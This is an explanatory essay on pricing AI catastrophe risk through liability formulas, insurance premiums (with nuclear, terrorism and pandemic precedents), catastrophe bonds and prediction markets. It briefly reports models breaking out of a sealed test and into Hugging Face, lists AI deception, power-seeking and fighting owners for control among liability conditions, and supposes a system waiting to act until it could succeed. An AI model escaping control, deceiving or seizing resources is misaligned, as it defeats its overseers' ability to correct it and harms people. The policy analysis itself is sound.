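H is the harm done, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. The exponent n counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
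- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $5 million, F is 2 and an accident does $10 million of harm. The owner pays $60 million if two of the conditions are present and $3.84 billion if all eight are.

An underwriter could price this more easily than Weil's punitive damages, because no jury has to estimate the chance of a disaster. But the formula is crude. Agents that do a wide range of tasks are now ordinary products, so with these numbers even a $1,000 mistake could cost $20 million. Weil objects that the conditions are matters of degree, and that Hanson has no good reason to weight them equally. Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but they would still have to decide, for example, whether a system's values had changed "greatly".

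### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Both proposals assume that a model will usually cause a smaller accident before it causes a catastrophe, and that preventing one helps prevent the other. The second assumption holds only if the two have similar causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP had a low rate of personal injuries, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same equipment were a much better warning.

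Similarly, a chatbot's invented refund policy probably provides little evidence about the chance of an epidemic. The models that broke out of a sealed test in July 2026 are more relevant, since a system that permanently escaped its developer might exploit similar weaknesses. Their breakout suggests that near misses happen for at least some kinds of loss of control. Weil expects other near misses from systems that try to gain power and fail, or that pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether anyone catches them later.

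Filan raises the opposite possibility, that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system that planned ahead might also wait until it was likely to succeed. Weil accepts that some dangers may come without warning, and in an article for the Institute for Law & AI he acknowledges that liability handles these badly.

When near misses are rare, the required award is also harder to collect, because it has to be larger. In the drug example, the award was $10 billion with a 10% chance of an accident. With a 1% chance it would be $100 billion, which most developers couldn't pay.

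Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without preventing large ones. Suppose a filter stops a model from deceiving patients but leaves the cause of the deception intact. The developer has fewer accidents, but the risk of a disaster stays the same. Weil's formula makes up for this by raising the punitive damages in the accidents that remain, but if the filter eliminates them all, the developer pays nothing. He acknowledges this danger and wants courts to give heavy weight to E_P, so juries would have to judge which small accidents share a cause with large ones. Underwriters have to make the same judgment when they decide which incidents should raise a premium.

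### Is a premium large enough to matter?

At the rates Trout gathered from insurers, a $500 million catastrophe policy would cost $30–50 million a year. At its July 2026 pace, Anthropic brings in that much revenue in four to seven hours. If the insurer offered a 20% discount for better safeguards, Anthropic would save at most $10 million a year, or about 80 minutes of revenue.

A discount of that size could still pay for a few engineers or an outside audit, but it would hardly affect the decision to release a model. If a new model would bring in $5 billion of profit a year, delaying it by a month to run more tests would cost over $400 million. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The leaders of these companies have described the race to build advanced AI as a contest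 over the future of humanity, so money may not be their main concern.

The same premium could be decisive for a small company. Trout put the annualized revenue of the French developer Mistral at about $30 million in 2025, so a catastrophe policy could have cost more than the company's entire revenue.

Premiums are small for the leading developers largely because policies cover so little of the harm. If an insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion loss, the expected loss alone would be $1 billion a year at a 0.1% risk, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue. At a 1% risk it would be $10 billion, or about 15%, and halving the risk would save the company $5 billion a year, enough to justify delaying the new model for a year. With a $500 million limit, the same improvement would save the insurer $2.5 million. If the law required developers to have insurance before releasing a model, an insurer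 could have much more influence by refusing cover than by raising its price.

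## What premiums revealed about nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risk

Insurers have priced other catastrophes, some of which later happened, so their record is a rough test of whether a premium shows how dangerous something is. Cristian Trout collects several cases in an appendix to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concludes that insurers price catastrophes competently when they recognise the risk beforehand but fail badly otherwise. His strongest example of success is nuclear power.

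### One accident in 400 reactor-years

In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a reactor's core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In March 1979, after only about 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the US, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. He adds that a 1992 review of actual events showed the insurers' figure was more accurate.

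The 1981 study is by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They were designing a new kind of cover for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to pay for closing down a reactor after an accident. To estimate how often that would happen, they took the premiums for four existing kinds of nuclear insurance and worked backwards:

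P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

P is the annual probability of a major claim, R is the premium, and N is the share of the premium spent on expenses. F is the share of all losses from major claims, and S is what one such claim costs the insurer. A adjusts for interest, refunds and any extra premiums the insurer can collect after an accident.

The average reactor paid $380,000 a year for liability cover. Chernick and colleagues subtracted 30% for expenses and assumed that 99% of losses came from major claims, which left about $263,000 a year to cover those claims. They guessed that a major claim would cost $73–93 million, which implied an annual probability per reactor of between 1 in 353 and 1 in 277. Adjusting for A and including cheaper policies widened the range to between 1 in 571 and 1 in 219. Premiums for commercial insurance of the reactors themselves implied a similar probability. Premiums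 at two mutuals owned by electricity companies implied much wider ranges (1 in 757 to 1 in 64 for one of them), because outsiders didn't know how far the mutuals planned to rely on extra premiums after an accident. The study's final estimate for the commercial insurers was about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

But these were premiums for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then the US had had one such accident in 517 reactor-years of its standard type of reactor, or one in 416 counting only large reactors, so anyone could have reached roughly 1 in 400 by counting. Chernick and colleagues also used the costs of Three Mile Island to estimate S and F. Their result therefore can't show that insurers anticipated the accident.

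### What insurers charged before the accident

A fairer test needs a premium from before 1979. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* describes an estimate that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, prepared for a 1973 licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor. The price of each further million fell to $1,000 at $40 million and stayed there up to the $95 million limit. Denenberg assumed that 42% of the premium went on expenses. The remaining $580 per million implied a 1 in 1,700 annual chance of an accident that large.

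The liability claims from Three Mile Island were settled for $25 million. Wood calculates that the 1973 premiums implied a probability of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year for a loss of that size, while Rasmussen's figures implied 1 in 33,000. Over 500 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident was about 38% if the insurers' figure was right and 1.5% if Rasmussen's was. One accident can't establish which figure was right, but it is evidence for the insurers' figure, under which it was about 25 times as likely.

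Wood's comparison is also better than comparing 1 in 400 with 1 in 20,000, because those two numbers describe different events. An accident can close a reactor permanently without melting its core, and Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The team's figure for a catastrophic accident was about one in a million, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (2011). Wood's comparison may still be imperfect, since Chernick and colleagues suspect that the $25 million included costs that Rasmussen's team did not try to count.

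Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 may be only a minimum price with the expenses taken off. The general manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that under existing arrangements no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, and insurers charged exactly that above $40 million. They would presumably have charged the same if they had thought the chance was 1 in a million. At $25 million the rate was about $1,600 per million, not much above the minimum. Wood also points out that the price stayed flat between $40 million and $95 million, although larger accidents should be rarer. Insurers may have wanted extra payment for taking on the larger risk.

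Insurers and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an antinuclear group, both disagreed with Rasmussen. The group's rough corrections raised his team's estimate of expected damage by a factor of about 60. Wood finds that fitting the study to Three Mile Island requires a factor of about 66. Premiums were therefore more accurate than the official estimate, but a critic with no money at stake was at least as accurate as the premiums.

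Premiums were also moving in the wrong direction. Three years before the accident, the insurance brokers Deitchman and King (1976) reported in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* that insurers had cut rates significantly and paid large refunds because the nuclear industry's safety record was so good.

The insurers who covered damage to the reactors themselves looked just as comfortable. By the end of 1971 they had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses, a loss ratio of about 32%. *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* points out that one accident could still cost more than twice all the premiums they had ever earned. By the end of 1979 those premiums totalled $242 million, by Chernick and colleagues' figures, and the property claim for Three Mile Island was $300 million. Interest on earlier premiums would have covered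 some of the gap, but the claim still exceeded 22 years of premiums in a market that existed because the risk was widely recognised.

### How much of the premium was loading?

Chernick and colleagues give an average liability premium of $380,000. If Rasmussen's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of a meltdown was right, and every meltdown used the full $160 million limit, expected claims were $8,000 a year, about 2% of the premium. The other 98% would have to be loading.

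Chernick and colleagues thought this very unlikely. The commercial pools could lose at most $460 million in one accident, and foreign reinsurers would pay half. The other half was about 4% of one year's profits for the large US insurers that took part. A loss that small shouldn't worry insurers, so the study assumed that they added no charge for bearing risk on top of the 30% already set aside for expenses.

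The answer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the liability pool had to hold $160 million in case of an accident, and that its investors wanted 8% a year on it, as in the earlier examples. Split among about 70 reactors, that return would cost $183,000 per reactor each year. Expenses would take another $114,000, leaving $83,000 for expected claims and implying a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If investors wanted 12%, nothing would be left for claims. The premium therefore rules out Rasmussen's number only if we also accept that insurers had little reason to charge for capital.

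In 1995, insurance for a reactor at Darlington in Ontario cost $125,000, with cover capped at $75 million. *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) treats the premium as roughly the expected payout and ignores any loading, the amount insurers add on top of expected claims. On that assumption, a full claim would come once in 600 years. If the premium did include loading, the implied frequency would be lower.

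### Did later evidence favour the insurers?

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), the review that Trout cites, describes how NRC staff went through reactor incidents from 1969 to 1990 and estimated how likely each had been to end in core damage. They found that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s. They believed the trend but warned that the absolute level was very uncertain, partly because the method used generic failure rates and left out earthquakes and floods. The review is therefore useful evidence about whether reactors became safer, but weak evidence for any particular estimate of the risk, including the insurers'.

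An earlier study of the same kind supports the insurers more directly. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (NRC 1982), or between 1 in 588 and 1 in 222 per reactor-year. Chernick and colleagues' 1 in 400 falls inside that range. But the two figures agree partly because both draw on Three Mile Island, one of three events that produced most of the earlier estimate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, called that estimate thirty times too high (NRC 1983). INPO's calculation had an obvious downward bias, because it added reactor-years up to 1982 but none of the near misses from 1979 to 1982.

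Premiums then rose through the 1980s. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, give an average of about $800,000 for the same $160 million of liability cover, more than twice the 1981 figure. They assume that 60% of the premium went on administration and that an accident with serious harm to the public would cost the insurers $35 million on average. The premium then implies a 0.9% chance of such an accident per reactor-year, at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. With 100 reactors, that would mean roughly one a year, but the US has had none since. Dubin and Rothwell suggest that the insurance was extremely expensive to run, that insurers saw far more danger than the regulator did, or both. Policyholders also got some of their premiums back, including, for example, a 1983 refund of 37% of what they had paid in 1973.

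| Premiums from | Event | Chance per reactor-year implied by premiums | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | A $25 million loss to outsiders | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1981 | A major claim, roughly comparable to an accident that closes the reactor | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 (core melt) |
| 1987 | A large release that seriously harms the public | 1 in 110 | 1 in 3,300 (core melt) |

Some of the rise in the implied risk comes from inflation and different assumptions. But the event in the bottom row should be the rarest of the three, and according to Taylor, reactors were getting safer. Insurers charged more after the accident than before it, even though the danger had probably fallen.

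### Site surcharges

Differences in premiums between reactors may be a better guide to risk than the overall premium level. Once a reactor had operated for two years, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of commercial insurers, adjusted the reactor's liability premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor", which ranged from a 20% discount to a 30% surcharge. According to Dubin and Rothwell, the factor was based on radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and the soundness of the containment, the structure that keeps radiation in.

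Trout reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports on each plant and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private, though he doesn't say how strongly. The correlation with the NRC's reports is partly automatic, because regulatory performance is one of the factor's inputs. The correlation with INPO's index is more impressive because it suggests that someone who saw only the surcharges could have learned something the industry didn't publish, unless the insurers and INPO were both reacting to the same well-known incidents.

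The surcharges were small, though. Other things being equal, the premium for the worst reactor was about 1.6 times that for the best, while engineering studies of individual plants produced estimates of the annual chance of a meltdown that varied 500-fold, from 0.0002% to 0.1%. Some of that variation surely comes from differences between the studies. Size and location had a larger effect on the premium. In 1981, premiums for liability cover ranged from $273,000 to $750,000, mainly because some reactors were bigger or had more people and property nearby. The premium for a well-run reactor near a city could easily be higher than for a badly run one in a desert. An outsider who wanted to know which reactor was safer therefore needed to see the rating factor itself, not just the premium. The same would be true of frontier developers with different numbers of customers.

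### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers normally covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. A price of zero, read as a probability, would imply no chance of a terrorism loss. This was silent cover, much like the cover for AI losses in older policies today.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage, making them the most expensive event in insurance history at the time. Insurers and reinsurers lost much of their capital. They quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it, and they also raised prices and cut cover for unrelated risks. Chicago's O'Hare Airport ended up paying more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before.

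While the cover was free, its price gave observers no information about the danger. The price insurers charged months later probably wasn't a good estimate either, because it also reflected their shortage of capital. Observers could therefore learn very little from it.

Earlier attacks in the US and abroad had done hundreds of millions of dollars of damage and given insurers some warning, but US insurers barely reacted. Trout says in their defence that governments and financial markets missed the danger too. Since 2001, specialist firms have sold models of terrorism risk, and there is some evidence that premiums differ between industries according to risk. Underwriters say privately that they doubt the models but find them better than nothing.

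### Two kinds of insurer in one pandemic

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well, according to Trout. They had planned for a pandemic using records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread, and European solvency rules required them to hold capital for one.

Life insurers' survival of COVID-19 doesn't show that they had priced pandemic risk correctly. The disease killed mostly old people, who presumably have less life insurance than parents of young children, so a pandemic that killed young adults might have cost insurers much more. Nobody could have inferred the chance of a pandemic from a life insurance premium either, because nearly all of the premium pays for ordinary deaths.

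Business interruption insurance pays for income that a company loses when it can't operate. Insurers that sold it took heavy losses in 2020 from a risk that they hadn't included in their premiums. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns or the supply failures that followed. Many also believed that their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled that the wording didn't.

### Did insurers fail only on risks they hadn't recognised?

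Trout's conclusion distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Insurers knew that reactors could melt down and that pandemics could kill policyholders, even if they couldn't say exactly how often. They had never considered attacks on the scale of September 11, or what a pandemic would do to business interruption policies. Trout doubts any other institution would have done better with the risks that insurers missed.

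Trout sorts the cases into recognised and unrecognised risks after knowing how they ended, which is a problem for his argument. Insurers knew about terrorism, since they had already paid claims for it. Some business interruption insurers had tried to exclude pandemics, so they had considered that risk too. Insurers did miss the scale of the attacks and the length of the lockdowns, as Trout could reply, but almost any disaster has some feature that nobody expected. He also attributes cyber insurers' losses in 2020 to the unforeseen pandemic, although their loss ratio had begun to rise a year earlier. If every bad result counts as an unrecognised risk, no result could show that insurers misprice the risks they recognise.

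Another problem is that Trout judges pricing by whether insurers stayed profitable, which they can do even when premiums are a poor guide to the risk. Limits on coverage help insurers stay profitable whatever the true risk is, and Trout acknowledges that limits protected the nuclear insurers. Rasmussen's team thought that the very worst reactor accident could do $14 billion of property damage, while the liability insurers could lose at most $160 million, a maximum they have hardly raised since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. An insurer can also make a steady profit by charging ten times too much, and the 1987 premiums may be an example.

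The choice of cases also makes insurers look a little better than they should. They sold cover in all four of Trout's areas, so their premiums and claims could be judged. When insurers recognise a risk but refuse to cover it, as they did with the millennium bug, they set no price that could turn out to be wrong.

A narrower test avoids the hindsight by checking whether insurers estimated the risk before the disaster and included it in their premiums. Nuclear and life insurers did, but terrorism and business interruption insurers didn't. Anyone could have checked this in 2000 or 2019. The test reliably identifies premiums that contain no information about a risk. Premiums that pass it may still be inaccurate, and the nuclear record suggests that they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

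### Where the AI hazards fall

| Hazard | Have insurers recognised it? | Do they charge for it? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers from a chatbot | Yes | Yes, in some new policies | Ordinary business risks |
| A flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use | Yes | Rarely | Terrorism before 2001 |
| An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems | Yes, since 2026 at the latest | Rarely, and older wording is unclear | Business interruption in 2020 |
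| An epidemic that someone starts with a model's help | Yes | At most within life insurers' general allowance for pandemics | Life insurance in 2020 |
| Loss of control over an advanced system | Some have | Apparently not | None |

Most of these hazards pass Trout's test because insurers have heard of them, but only chatbot errors clearly pass the narrower test. Premiums for silent cover, for example, would probably be the same if a shared flaw were ten times as likely.

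Life insurance is an exception because it generally pays when a policyholder dies of a disease, whoever started the epidemic. Life insurers therefore already carry some of the risk that an AI model helps a terrorist cause an epidemic. But they estimate pandemic risk largely from past epidemics, none of which involved AI. If a new AI model doubled the chance of an engineered outbreak, their method would not raise premiums until someone manually adjusted the risk model.

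Insurers are writing AI exclusions before a catastrophe, which US insurers generally didn't do for terrorism. But business interruption insurers also had exclusions before the pandemic, and they learned only in court how much protection those exclusions gave them.

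## Catastrophe bonds, prediction markets and expert surveys

When insurers exclude a risk, others may still be willing to estimate it. Investors could buy bonds that lose value in an AI disaster, traders could bet on whether one will happen, and a government could pay experts for honest estimates.

### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s, mostly to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors held a record $65.6 billion of them at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers in January 2026 that frontier developers should issue them too:

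1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to hedge funds and other large investors.
2. That company keeps the investors' money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which does the job of a premium.
4. If a disaster defined in the contract happens, some or all of the collateral goes towards paying for it. If not, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

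Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money at the start, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer's finances. A bond can also cover a single kind of disaster, while a liability premium reflects many kinds of claim.

Reti and Weil guess that investors in AI catastrophe bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money per year on average and would want a coupon of 10–14%. They think a leading developer could plausibly spend about $10 million a year on coupons. Five developers would then pay $50 million a year between them, enough to support $350–500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years with regulation and more confident investors.

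Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk and would presumably gain customers from such a market. Other man-made risks have been slow to reach the bond market. Artemis reports in *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* that the first bond to cover terrorism in the US appeared only in 2026, almost 25 years after the September 11 attacks, and raised $67.5 million.

### From a coupon to a probability

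Reti and Weil calculate the coupon like this:

Coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

The coupon equals the expected loss times one plus the multiple, so an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6 give the coupon of 10–14%. Someone who saw only the coupon could estimate the expected loss by dividing the coupon by one plus the multiple. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% a year if the multiple is 2, but 1.7% if it is 6.

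Bond traders define "multiple" differently, as Artemis's *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* explains. They divide the spread (what investors receive on top of interest from the collateral) by the expected loss, so multiplying the expected loss by the multiple gives the full spread, with nothing to add. Reti and Weil take their historical range of 2 to 5 from Artemis's data but put their own multiples into a different formula. By the market's definition, their 10–14% is a multiple of 5 to 7.

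| Multiple | Expected loss implied by a 12% payment, Reti and Weil's formula | The same, market definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 2.0% |

This small error hardly affects the proposal. At market multiples of 4 to 6, the same $50 million a year would have supported about $420–625 million of cover.

It's harder to know which multiple to use. Artemis reports that the average for new bonds was 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023, 3.14 in the same quarter of 2025 and 2.29 in 2026. At those averages, a bond with an expected loss of 2% would have paid about 9.6% in 2023 and 4.6% in 2026. The difference comes mainly from the price of capital, which distorts insurance premiums in the same way.

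Cyberattacks are probably a better comparison for AI than hurricanes. The insurer Beazley issued cyber bonds with multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 in 2024, and its latest cyber bonds had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. A 12% spread implies an expected loss of about 5.2% at the 2026 average multiple for all bonds, but about 1.1% at Beazley's 2024 multiples. An observer who didn't know how nervous investors were about AI could easily misjudge the expected loss by a factor of five.

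A single multiple is also a poor description of how investors price these bonds. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, studied bonds issued between 1998 and 2008. For those that covered US windstorms, they found that:

Spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss

They interpret the constant as the return investors want for putting their capital at risk, and they suspect the 2.40 reflects doubt about the estimate of expected loss. Both numbers would presumably be higher for AI. If a developer with these terms halved its expected loss from 2% to 1%, its spread would fall by only about 30%, from 8.1% to 5.7%. *Catastrophe risk pricing*, which uses about 250 bonds, likewise finds that prices depend on the type of disaster and the wider capital market as well as on expected loss.

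### What would trigger the bond?

A catastrophe bond's price can at best reveal the chance of whatever event the contract names. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger.

A court judgment against the developer would be an accurate but slow trigger for a catastrophe bond. Victims and investors might wait years for a ruling, and the bond's price would depend on how judges interpret negligence as well as on what the model might do.

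A parametric trigger is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission. Investors would know quickly whether they had lost their money. But one reader of the article asked how such a contract would treat a fund legally held by a person who takes orders from an AI. Leung and colleagues say AI catastrophe bonds haven't appeared because nobody has found an acceptable parametric trigger. An outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model could meet the trigger without much loss to insured businesses, or businesses could lose a lot of money in an accident that doesn't meet it. The developer may also be the only one with the records that show whether the event happened.

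The third possibility is to add up AI losses across the industry and pay when the total passes a threshold. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but all developers would share the consequences of one developer's carelessness. The price would also measure the danger of the whole industry, which would be useful to a regulator interested in frontier AI in general but not to a hospital choosing a model.

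Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. There is little existing practice to draw on for parametric triggers. According to Artemis, they accounted for about 3% of the catastrophe bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, while 81% used the issuer's own insured losses as the trigger.

### Have bond prices predicted disasters?

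Issuers normally hire a specialist firm to model the expected loss, and investors start from its estimate. Tomunen (2021) finds that actual losses have been very close to modelled ones, though with a large margin of error. The consultancy Lane Financial finds a larger gap, calculating that bonds should have lost about $7.7 billion over 23 years but lost $4.958 billion, according to Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag*. Lane Financial says its method might be wrong, or investors may just have been lucky.

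Both comparisons test the models rather than the market, so they don't show whether investors demand higher spreads before periods of heavy losses. *Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?* compares weekly spreads from 2010 to 2024 with later losses from US weather disasters. When spreads were one percentage point higher, losses two weeks later were $1.62 billion higher. The relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level one and two weeks ahead, but beyond six weeks it was not significant even at the 10% level.

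Even the two-week result is weaker than it looks. About 70% of the weeks had no recorded disaster, and the chapter's statistical method treats those zeros as negative values cut off at zero. The effect on average actual losses is therefore only about 30% of $1.62 billion, or roughly $0.5 billion. The chapter concludes that seasons don't explain the result, but it controls for them with a straight-line trend over weeks 1 to 52, which can't represent a hurricane season that peaks in September. Investors may also have been using forecasts of storms that had already formed.

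A regulator would want at least several months' notice of a dangerous AI model, and these bonds gave no reliable warning that far ahead, even for disasters that happen every year.

### What investors would know about a developer

A frontier developer that issued a catastrophe bond would know much more than investors about the hazard. It could, for example, issue the bond shortly before releasing a model that had worried its own testers. An insurer that issues a hurricane bond knows its own customers well, but knows little more than investors do about the weather.

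Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Outside auditors would check the developers, who would have to publish measures of their risk. The bond's coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that rises when the score gets worse. They suggest that an industry body could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

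There is some evidence that openness can lower the return investors demand for bearing risk. Artemis reports that AM Best, a rating agency, thinks multiples on cyber bonds may have fallen more because issuers worked to explain their policies and models to investors than because the bonds became less novel. An AI developer might be more open to get the same benefit.

But if a formula sets the surcharge, the difference between two developers' coupons comes from the index. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, get the same score and both pay 10%, because the auditors missed the fault in Birch's safeguards. Investors can't tell from the coupons that Birch is more dangerous. Their own view of the risk could show up only in the bonds' resale price. Suppose they learn that the annual chance of a total loss is 1% for Alder and 3% for Birch, and they want an expected return of 8%.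 With a year left to run, $100 of Alder's bonds would sell for about $100.90 and $100 of Birch's for about $99.10.

This resale market gives bonds an advantage over annual premiums. Reti and Weil hope reinsurers would use it to hedge their own AI risks and learn a price for them. If OpenAI had issued a bond, investors could have marked it down on the day in July 2026 when the company acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

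Resale prices also react to other things. *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds* finds that Hurricane Katrina and the 2008 financial crisis significantly affected the premiums investors demanded. AI bonds would probably react more strongly to a financial crisis, because an AI disaster would hit AI shares at the same time as the bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. The bond's price would then depend partly on the cost of that bet.

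If the bonds didn't sell, that would be weak evidence of danger, much like an insurer's refusal to offer cover. Investors might decline to buy them because they distrust the trigger, don't understand AI or already own too many technology shares.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets are open to more people with views on AI risk than catastrophe bonds, which exclude those who don't manage a hedge fund. A prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens, such as an AI-caused accident that kills 1,000 people by 2036. If the contract costs 5 cents, traders as a group seem to put the chance at around 5%. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by buying or selling. Each contract covers only one event, and laboratory experiments suggest that this design helps.

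Many such markets attract very little money. If a biologist could improve the estimate with a month of research but could win at most $500 at current prices, she won't do the research. The traders who remain may be people who enjoy arguing about AI.

Long horizons cause a different problem. A trader who is certain the accident won't happen can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 in ten years if it doesn't. But if savings earn 4% a year, $1 in ten years is worth only about 68 cents today. The trader has no reason to pay more than that for the contract, so the price of the accident contract could stay as high as 32 cents without attracting anyone to correct it. An exchange can fix much of this by paying interest on traders' deposits, provided traders trust the exchange to survive for ten years.

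A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. If a regulator used the price to set fees, a developer might save $10 million by spending $100,000 to push the price down. In a large market, this would attract better-informed traders who could profit by betting against the developer, but traders in a small market might not have enough cash to push the price back up. Worse, a trader could profit by causing a small accident, or an employee by failing to prevent one.

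An ordinary prediction market contract can't price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster that people survive and a 3% chance of one that kills everyone. A contract that pays $1 if either happens should cost 5 cents to reflect the total danger. But it would cost about 2 cents, because buyers could collect only if people survived, and traders have no reason to care which contracts they hold if everyone dies. If researchers then discovered that extinction was twice as likely, the price would barely change.

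### Payment before the disaster

People who disagree about extinction can still bet if the pessimist is paid up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

The chance of doom at which Yudkowsky would break even depends on the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at which he could borrow. It is 50% at a rate of zero, 35% at 2% and 6% at 5%. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay after 13 years, even though the pessimist has a strong reason to spend the money. Large bets would need collateral, but a pessimist who has to lock up the money can't spend it before the predicted catastrophe. I suspect this is why such bets have mostly been small and between people who know each other's reputations.

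Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed making developers buy "apocalypse insurance", with premiums that depend on how they behave and that reckless developers could not afford. Nobody could claim on the policy after a catastrophe, so the premiums could only help by changing developers' behaviour beforehand. They might well make developers more careful, but somebody first has to decide how each kind of behaviour changes the premium. If a regulator decides, the premium only reflects what the regulator already believed about the risk.

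Auctioning permits might not avoid this problem. If a government allowed only three large training runs a year and sold the permits to the highest bidders, the winners would be the companies that expected to earn the most if all went well, and they could be the most dangerous. Another idea is to create eleven tradeable votes on each training run and require the developer to buy six. Voteholders might charge more for a run that frightened them, but they would keep the money whether or not their fears were justified, so the system wouldn't gradually move money and influence towards better forecasters.

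Traders in prediction markets can learn only from questions that eventually resolve. They could bet on whether a model will fail a particular safety test by June, or whether a court will hold a developer liable for a suicide. Such markets could work reasonably well, but someone would still have to judge how much a failed test raises the chance of a catastrophe.

### What interest rates might reveal

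Some economists look for evidence in the large, existing market for borrowing and lending. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the world within a few decades. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and none if they expect to be dead. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

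A standard formula from economics makes the argument more precise:

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 2.5%. A 3% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 5.5%, while growth of 10% without that risk would raise it to 11%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish saw no such rise in long-term rates and concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly.

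This method avoids one weakness of prediction markets, because people who fear extinction can act on that fear now by borrowing and spending. But interest rates rise whether people expect a boom or a disaster, so they can't be used to distinguish the two. Even an alarming annual extinction risk of 0.1% would also be hard to detect, because it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to interest rates, which can move by that much in a day.

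Critics doubt that interest rates contain even this much information. Someone who expects extinction in 2040 can't borrow a fortune to spend beforehand, because banks lend against income and property. A fund manager could bet that rates will rise, but would make money only if other investors changed their minds before the extinction. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, and people who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell. Investors may have become less worried about extreme outcomes, or expected slower growth in consumption. Either way, the fall in yields is hard to interpret as a sign of rising fear of extinction.

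### Share prices and limited liability

Shares in a frontier developer should be more sensitive to that company's own accidents. Alphabet and Meta shares have traded for years, but most of the companies' value comes from other businesses such as advertising. Anthropic filed for its listing only in October 2026, so it has no trading history to show how investors react to its safety problems.

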